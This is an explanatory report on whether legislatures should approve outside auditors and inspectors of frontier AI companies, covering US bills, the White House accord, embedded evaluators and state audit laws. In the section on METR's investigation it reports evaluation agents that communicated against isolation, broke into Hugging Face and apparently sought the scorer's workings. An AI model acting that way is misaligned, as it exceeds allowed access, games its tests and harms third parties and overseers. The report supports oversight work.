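# Legislative approval of external auditors and inspectors of frontier AI developers

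## What it means for a legislature to approve an auditor or inspector

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of their models can carry out cyberattacks, and governments fear that others could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Outside firms, nonprofits and governments have therefore begun to check the models and the precautions around them. Lawmakers in several countries are deciding how much of this checking to write into law. They must also decide whether a legislature should have a say in who does the checking and what those people may see.

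In the United States, as of early December 2026, an outside laboratory that wants to test a company's unreleased model and read its records of safety tests and accidents needs the company's permission, and no federal law obliges the company to agree. Six technology companies accepted the idea of outside audits in a White House accord that September, but the accord is voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Bills before Congress would change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones, each of which would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a regime for evaluating advanced models. Under one bill, government staff would do the testing, while the other two would rely on independent outside organizations. If one of these bills passed, Congress would have given part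 of the approval in advance, and a company's refusal would no longer be enough to decide whether outsiders could test its model.

### Auditors, inspectors and embedded evaluators

An external auditor is an outside organization that checks a developer's safety practices against a stated standard, usually under a contract the developer pays for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for such audits, recommends that they assess the whole organization, not just one model. This includes its information security, how it makes safety decisions, and its internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of a model. An audit this broad requires documents and interviews as well as a model to test.

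An inspector has public or treaty authority to enter premises or examine systems, with or without the developer's consent. An embedded evaluator has the developer's agreement to work inside the organization with continuing access to its models and staff.

Auditors, embedded evaluators and inspectors differ in what they can do when a company refuses to cooperate. An auditor can withhold its certificate or withdraw from the contract. An embedded evaluator has to leave. An inspector can ask a court or a regulator to compel access. Bills do not always use the labels this way. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would "embed" government evaluators in AI companies, but they would be inspectors because the law would put them there.

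A legislature can approve a person, such as the head of an inspectorate, an organization, or a scope of access. Legislatures more often leave the approval of organizations to an official, as the FRONTIER Act would by having the Commerce Department license private verifiers. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 concerns scope of access. It would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, as MeriTalk reported in *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Approving one of the three does not approve the others. For example, an inspector confirmed by the Senate who has no right to read training records may learn less than an auditor whom no legislature approved but whose contract gives access to every file.

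### Five points at which a legislature can act

The broadest decision is to pass an authorizing statute, a law that creates an audit or inspection regime and sets its powers without naming the people who will carry it out. For example, a parliament might require every company above a certain threshold of computing power to admit a licensed auditor once a year and hand over its test records. Parliament would decide whether audits happen and how far they reach, while a ministry would choose all the personnel.

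Confirmation is a legislature's vote on a named person for an office. In the United States, the Senate does this through its power of advice and consent. For example, a president might nominate a retired aviation-safety official to run a new AI inspectorate. If a senator discovered at the hearing that she owned shares in a developer, she could sell them before the Senate voted to confirm her. She could then hire two hundred inspectors without a Senate vote on any of them. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, proposed a similar arrangement. The Senate would have confirmed an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety with experience in national security, and that official would have chosen the staff of the office that reviewed models before deployment. The senators introduced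 the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed with that Congress about two weeks later.

Statutes tend to leave the details of access to regulations, but a legislature can retain some control over those too. Under deemed consent, a draft regulation counts as approved if the legislature does not reject it by a set deadline. For example, an inspectorate might draft a rule allowing its staff to copy a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, onto a government computer. If Parliament has forty days to reject the draft and holds no vote in that time, the rule takes effect.

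When inspectors operate under a treaty, a legislature may have to vote twice. Suppose twelve countries sign a treaty to let international inspectors visit large data centers. In one of these countries, the government cannot ratify the treaty, or formally bind the state to it, until parliament consents. Parliament consents on the condition that inspectors give 72 hours' notice. A year later, it passes implementing legislation, the domestic law that requires private companies to admit the inspectors. Until that law passes, the inspectors have a treaty right that no local court will enforce against a company.

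Finally, a legislature can review what the inspectors found. For example, a committee might read the inspectorate's annual report, see that one company refused three requests for its incident logs, and summon the chief executive. Committees already do something similar without an inspection law. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

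Review depends on information reaching the reviewers, an issue that two Senate letters raised in 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Senator Ted Budd sent to two senior officials on June 26, concerned reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. In August, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) stated more broadly that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures" when it uses authority that Congress has delegated to it.

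### The case for approval

Few writers or politicians argue directly about whether a legislature should approve AI auditors, so most of the arguments come from the wider debate on oversight bodies. One exception is a post on the forum LessWrong about the July version of the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the official who licenses verifiers (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. But it says the difference is probably a quirk of naming, so it hardly offers a full theory of confirmation.

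The theory has to come from a neighboring subject, the government's own use of AI. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress approve the riskiest of these uses. Congress would list certain functions, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and ban the use of AI in them by default. The president would then submit a detailed proposal for a particular system, including its safeguards and permitted users, and Congress would negotiate over it and pass an ordinary law to allow it. O'Keefe argues from democratic legitimacy. The Senate confirms department heads because they hold great power, and if a few AI systems come to do most of a department's work, their design matters as much as the choice of its head. He also makes the practical point that legislators cannot foresee every design choice but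 can judge a specific proposal.

Only part of this applies to inspectors. An inspector who can delay a company's most valuable product wields public power, and legislators can question a nominee about past conduct in ways no statute could specify in advance. But O'Keefe mainly worries about an AI system that does the work of a whole bureaucracy and never refuses an order, whereas human inspectors can refuse orders and resign. He also concedes that the number of Senate-confirmed posts is "arguably already too large." A skeptic can fairly reply that elected members confer enough legitimacy when they pass the authorizing statute.

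More evidence supports independence from the executive. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI in April 2026, and that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials of the center, by then renamed, to report informally to a White House office. No legislature had voted on CAISI's leaders, and no statute set out its role.

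The case of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director and one of the two men to whom Budd had written, suggests that a vote alone would not have helped. The Senate confirmed him, but the administration still replaced him, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Confirmation controls how a person enters an office, not whether the president can dismiss that person at will. The statute has to address dismissal separately, if it can.

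Legislative approval also does not make an auditor independent of the company it audits. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading proposals for licensed private verifiers, the developer would typically select and pay the organization that certifies it. A legislature could approve every verifier and still leave each one with an incentive to please the developer. To remove that incentive, lawmakers would have to change who selects and pays the verifier. The essay proposes that developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers put their own money behind the risk assessment.

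Supporters also want powers that outlast a government. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. That seems right, since a president can drop a voluntary accord alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. But an inspectorate can keep its legal powers and still lack the money to hire inspectors. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, and a House spending ceiling limited the bill that would codify it to $20 million.

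The simplest argument for legislative approval is that it would give audits legal force. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organizations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to," and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Transformer makes the same complaint about CAISI, whose findings neither the government nor the companies are legally required to heed. The best reply is that developers may now show a trusted evaluator more than any law would require, and could cut back to the legal minimum once there is one. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by writing the access rules as a minimum that developers may exceed. The argument supports an authorizing statute but gives no reason for legislators to vote on individual auditors, which the letter does not ask them to do.

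### The case against approval

Opponents object most readily to the delay. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, praised the September accord because it needed neither legislation nor an international agreement "that could take years," as CBN reported in *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. The dates so far support his point. The companies signed on September 29, and the White House then gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The president can also veto any bill that passes.

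One answer from defenders of approval is that posts filled by the executive alone also fall vacant. CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months and left the center without a permanent head, as The Next Web reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

The other is a deadline with a default. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and would let the company deploy if the review wasn't finished in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A legislature could similarly bind itself to treat a nominee as confirmed after, say, sixty days without a vote. The default determines who is harmed by delays. Under Gottheimer's bill it would be the public, because models would be released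 without a completed review if the agency were too understaffed to meet the deadline.

Partisan bargaining is harder to solve with a deadline. Even members of the same party can fight over jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable fear, but argues that the executive will transform itself with AI whether or not Congress is functioning well, and that leaving it unchecked would be worse. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* warns that vetting inside the executive can also become political, which may let more dangerous models reach the market.

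Lobbying especially worries people on the right. The newsletter Amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, notes that OpenAI's lobbyists back provisions of the FRONTIER Act, and explains how audit rules can favor the firms that ask for them. Compliance is largely a fixed cost. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer and wait out a delay, while a laboratory of twelve engineers may run out of capital while waiting. The newsletter recommends published waiting times and written reasons whenever an assessor rejects a developer, and does not conclude that Congress should stay out. Leaving the decision to the executive does not prevent lobbying either, and a bill at least has a public text that its opponents can read. Transformer describes the government's decision to block two Anthropic models as the outcome of a "war of influence" among presidential advisers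 and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have counted for little.

A narrower problem is secrecy, since inspectors of a frontier developer would handle trade secrets, weights and perhaps classified test results. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can't replace government reviews because they lack the security clearances. Legislators don't need to see secret material to vote on an inspector's powers, so the risk of leaks arises mostly when a committee reviews the inspector's findings. O'Keefe proposes handling that risk through a congressional office with cleared staff and secure computers. But if the review is closed, the public can't tell whether the committee acted on what it read.

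One argument for private verifiers, as AI Frontiers summarizes it, is that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the laboratories that build them. O'Keefe proposes to narrow the gap with the same congressional office, which would have separate technical staff for the majority and the minority and some shared nonpartisan experts. Congress has not created the office. The Cairncross confirmation suggests that knowledge may not be enough. Senators questioned him about his lack of cybersecurity experience and confirmed him anyway. A person familiar with his later removal told the Journal that he had lacked the credentials for the job.

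Most of this evidence comes from one country in one unusually turbulent year. Audit regulators, public watchdogs and arms inspectors have longer records, and three questions make it possible to compare them with the AI bills:

1. What did the legislature approve: a person, an organization, a scope of access, or only the law that created the regime?
2. How long did it take, counting from the proposal to the day an auditor or inspector could start work?
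3. What did approval do to independence and access, in other words, who could dismiss or stop paying the inspectors, and what could they see without the company's consent?

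## How outside auditors enter AI companies now: voluntary agreements and US state laws

American AI companies invited the outsiders who now work inside them, without the approval of any national legislature. The invitations followed two promises in September 2026. On September 12, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and on September 29, six companies endorsed outside audits in the White House accord. A few states have passed their own laws, and Illinois will soon require the largest developers to have an annual audit.

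### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. President Trump signed it with leaders of six companies: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed on four layers of controls for any company that trains and deploys frontier models. The wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and in substance the layers are:

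1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

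Each company picks its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a method of testing. It also carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. One company could therefore hire a team for a year to read its training records while another paid a consultant for a week to confirm that it had a safety policy, and both could say they had kept the agreement. The cybersecurity expert Michael Adjei says in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters* that the findings go to the company's own board, and he calls this a lot to ask of organizations with an incentive to move fast.

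A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the promise itself is weak. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official says government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. This criticism is slightly overstated, since the signatories also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this." But they did not specify how much auditing the commitment requires.

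The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this looseness. The libertarian think tank likes that developers can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break a public commitment. That might work against a company that never hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to use against one that hired a weak auditor, because the accord does not define a good one.

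A better argument for keeping the choice away from the executive is that officials with the power to license auditors could use it to shut out groups they distrust. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review frontier models. Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. A legislature could limit the licensing power by writing auditors' qualifications into the statute, but the accord leaves the whole matter to the companies.

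### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, promised in an essay that the company would embed evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described the job. Evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models being trained, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to staff, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

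The first team to get this level of access came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the team's arrival on October 15, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

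Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of the models) remain off limits. An evaluator can probably do without most customer data. Architecture is harder to do without, because a model's design may affect how well anyone can monitor it. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that evaluators and developers often clash over information that a company may consider crucial intellectual property but an evaluator may need to assess a risk.

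Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

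Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic assigns the tiers and has said it will consider promoting SecureBio after the review.

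Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, since an examiner on site learns things that annual reports leave out. But METR works only under its agreement with Anthropic, while bank examiners work for a public regulator and a bank cannot dismiss them because it dislikes their conclusions.

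An earlier project shows how much evidence a company can redact. On November 5, METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to the Bot Mutiny blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR could freely share its broadest conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing,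 but they have to trust METR about much of the basis for its estimate.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would have shown competitors how to go faster. In the same statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the project began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November study, but the October terms let it redact only narrow categories. Reports by the embedded team should therefore contain more evidence, if Anthropic interprets those categories narrowly.

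METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covered the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An invited evaluator can apparently publish a conclusion that the company doesn't welcome, but METR could not make Anthropic act on it.

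### OpenAI's pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's promise the same day and spoke of "employee level" access. OpenAI took about a month longer than Anthropic to name its evaluators. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its own models. METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also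 publish findings.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

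OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that exist only inside the company. The second restriction is more serious. If Transluce found in December that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. Only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted version, which would include the finding. This arrangement resembles the fourth layer of the White House accord, and it protects the public only to the extent that the committee is willing to overrule management.

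Apollo's terms are also restrictive. Its team will work inside OpenAI for four months, but the company can withhold information by citing security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI also chooses which employees the team may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer with doubts about a safety test would therefore have to raise them with the employer's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees show outside researchers their blind spots. She also complained that no assessor could read the company's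 internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees outside the approved group. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's decision to admit credible evaluators voluntarily, but concludes that their access falls short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it does not mention employee-level access.

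### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had already given METR access that summer, after an accident. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or searching a network. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what its agents had done, and METR published the results on August 26.

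The investigators could study the agents' behavior, reasoning and communication. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be seeking information on how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than the answers to the test.

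Two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit did the work, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." The number of messages is probably unaffected, since ordinary software can count them. The conclusion about motive deserves more caution because it depends on interpreting many conversations.

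Six weeks was fast for a new kind of accident, and the investigators were open about the weaknesses of their work. But the company under investigation decided when they could come and how long they could stay. If it had not invited them back after the first two days, they would have had no right to return.

*Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, says that the FTC, which is investigating several AI companies, plans to compel testimony from METR as well as from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is correct, the government could obtain anything a company shows an evaluator, and some companies may become more careful about which evaluators they invite.

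### The missing rules for auditors

Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord comes from the audit business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody has defined who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so rules that favored accredited assessors would bring it customers. The article discloses this. Her example is still persuasive. In it, a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, and the firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report. The firm would be evaluating its own work if it had helped design the controls. Customers may also read the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the main risks lay outside the scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review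 of the assessors' quality.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors' commercial interest is part of this argument, but that does not make it wrong. A thorough audit costs more than a superficial one, so a company that needs only a certificate has a reason to buy the cheaper one.

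Evaluators have begun writing rules for themselves. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, quick publication and openness about redactions. Transluce will describe its conditions at OpenAI using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These rules help readers judge a report, but they bind only the evaluators who adopt them, so a developer that finds them inconvenient can hire an evaluator who hasn't.

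The best reply to the auditors is that voluntary access can start at once. METR's team was working inside Anthropic within five weeks of the company's promise, before anyone had agreed on a definition of a qualified evaluator. Under a licensing scheme, a regulator would have had to write standards and process applications first. The Cato Institute also worries that detailed rules drawn up in advance can be too prescriptive and harm innovation. Still, a government could adopt some of Desai's proposals, such as a duty to disclose conflicts of interest, without licensing evaluators or delaying their access.

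### The state laws

Illinois is the first state to require annual, independent third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices. According to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) in *AI: The Washington Report*, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and develop models using more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must also publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. A House discussion draft in Congress would suspend state laws on model development for three years, which could stop the audits before they begin.

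Illinois legislators required developers to undergo audits, but Hecht and colleagues describe no role for legislators or any state office in choosing the auditors. The attorney general alone enforces the act and can seek up to $3 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.6 percent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it would be trivial. Even so, a developer that dismisses its auditor can no longer go without one. It can still look for a more accommodating firm, which worries Desai and Sullivan.

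The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously on May 27, 2026, after the Senate had approved it, and the legislature sent it to Governor JB Pritzker on June 26. He had said he would sign it, and by October Crowell & Moring listed the audits among the requirements of existing state law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the first annual audits are expected in 2028, at least 18 months after the bill reached the governor. METR arrived at Anthropic 33 days after the company's promise. Anthropic can end that arrangement by itself, while a developer would have to persuade a legislature or a court to remove the Illinois audit requirement.

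California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring sees a similar idea in the accord's call for an independent external auditor. AB 1405 concerns a registry. The legislature thus approved a procedure that auditors go through, which is relevant to Desai's question of who is qualified. Registration does not give an auditor access to a developer or set a date for a first audit. A registered auditor still needs an invitation from a developer, or a law like the one in Illinois that requires the developer to hire an auditor.

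New York's RAISE Act, one of the 2025 laws on which Illinois modeled its own, does not require third-party audits, so New York legislators have no auditor to approve. The state relies on what developers disclose about their safety plans and serious incidents. Without an outside check, officials have little way of knowing what a company left out.

States can also try to obtain a company's records by suing it. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, ITPro reports. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the kind of internal messages that its invited assessors cannot read. But a lawsuit concerns past harm that a prosecutor already suspects, and it can take years.

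## The bills before the US Congress: licensed private verifiers or a federal board

Congress could override the Illinois audit law before the first audit. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national system of outside checks and stop states from enforcing their own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists four more sponsors, two from each party. Under the bill, private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would do the checks, whereas Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants companies to give unreleased models to the National Security Agency (NSA).

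### Who would choose the verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on the biggest companies. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

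Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor, who would not need a license, to check once a year whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the precautions behind it were good enough. If a company's framework promised to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company spent one afternoon on each test, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had kept its promise, but an IVO would have to judge whether an afternoon was enough.

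Under the IVO's standard, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Engineers can measure how often a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, but they can't determine by measurement how much faster drug discovery would have to be to justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic. Legislators usually make that kind of judgment themselves, or at least set a number, but the bill would leave it to a contractor and the official who licenses the contractor.

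That official is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the licensing rules, grant and revoke licenses, and have the power to order an extra assessment at any time. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary, a provision that takes up half a sentence in the bill's definitions. The bill doesn't require a Senate vote or any particular qualifications, and it provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The two sponsors' broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would also have had the Secretary appoint the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

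The Senate does confirm the Secretary, but senators at that hearing have a whole department to ask about. Whether an official with the Under Secretary's powers needs a Senate vote is a constitutional question. The drafters seem to have expected a lawsuit of some kind, since the section on emergency orders explicitly leaves courts free to hear claims that the Secretary's authority under the act is unconstitutional.

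Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level of precaution. The plan must set out the applicant's tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrections and check that a developer makes them, which subcontractors it will use, and what technical qualifications its staff have. Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

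Developers and evaluators agree that the field has few settled standards, so the strictness of these findings would depend on the Under Secretary. A cautious one could reject every applicant because nobody can prove that a test "ensures" safety, while a lenient one could accept any plausible plan.

Independence is also easier to show before an organization has clients. The developer would choose a licensed IVO and, in the usual arrangement, pay it. For the annual audit, the bill forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The section on IVOs contains neither ban and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. It also does not prevent a developer from replacing an IVO after an unfavorable report. If there were three licensed IVOs and four very large developers, losing one client could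 cost an IVO a third of its income or more.

The rules on losing a license create the opposite incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO that suspects a weakness therefore has a strong reason to put it in writing, which is probably the bill's best protection against lenient reports.

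A further provision weakens that protection by making a licensed IVO immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. There is a case for this immunity, since without it one disaster could bankrupt any nonprofit that had taken the job, and few would apply. But a merely careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license, and that depends on an official whom the Secretary alone appoints.

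### What a verifier could see

Section 5(e) of the bill gives an IVO a right of access that no outside evaluator has today. On request, a very large developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and any other information it reasonably needs for its assessment. The developer may impose only reasonable, narrow security and confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe in its report any important limit the developer places on its access.

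The voluntary arrangements give evaluators less access than an IVO would have. Anthropic doesn't give METR's team access to the internal design of its models, but an IVO could demand to see it if the assessment required it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, while an IVO could ask to interview the engineer who ran a particular safety test. The developer could still argue that the interview wasn't "reasonably necessary," and the IVO couldn't take that dispute to court itself. It would have to refer it to the US attorney general or to a state attorney general who had joined the scheme.

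A court could then order the company to comply and fine it up to $1 million for each day in violation. A month of refusal could cost the company $30 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million per violation in Illinois. An IVO would therefore have some of an inspector's legal backing, though the company would have chosen it.

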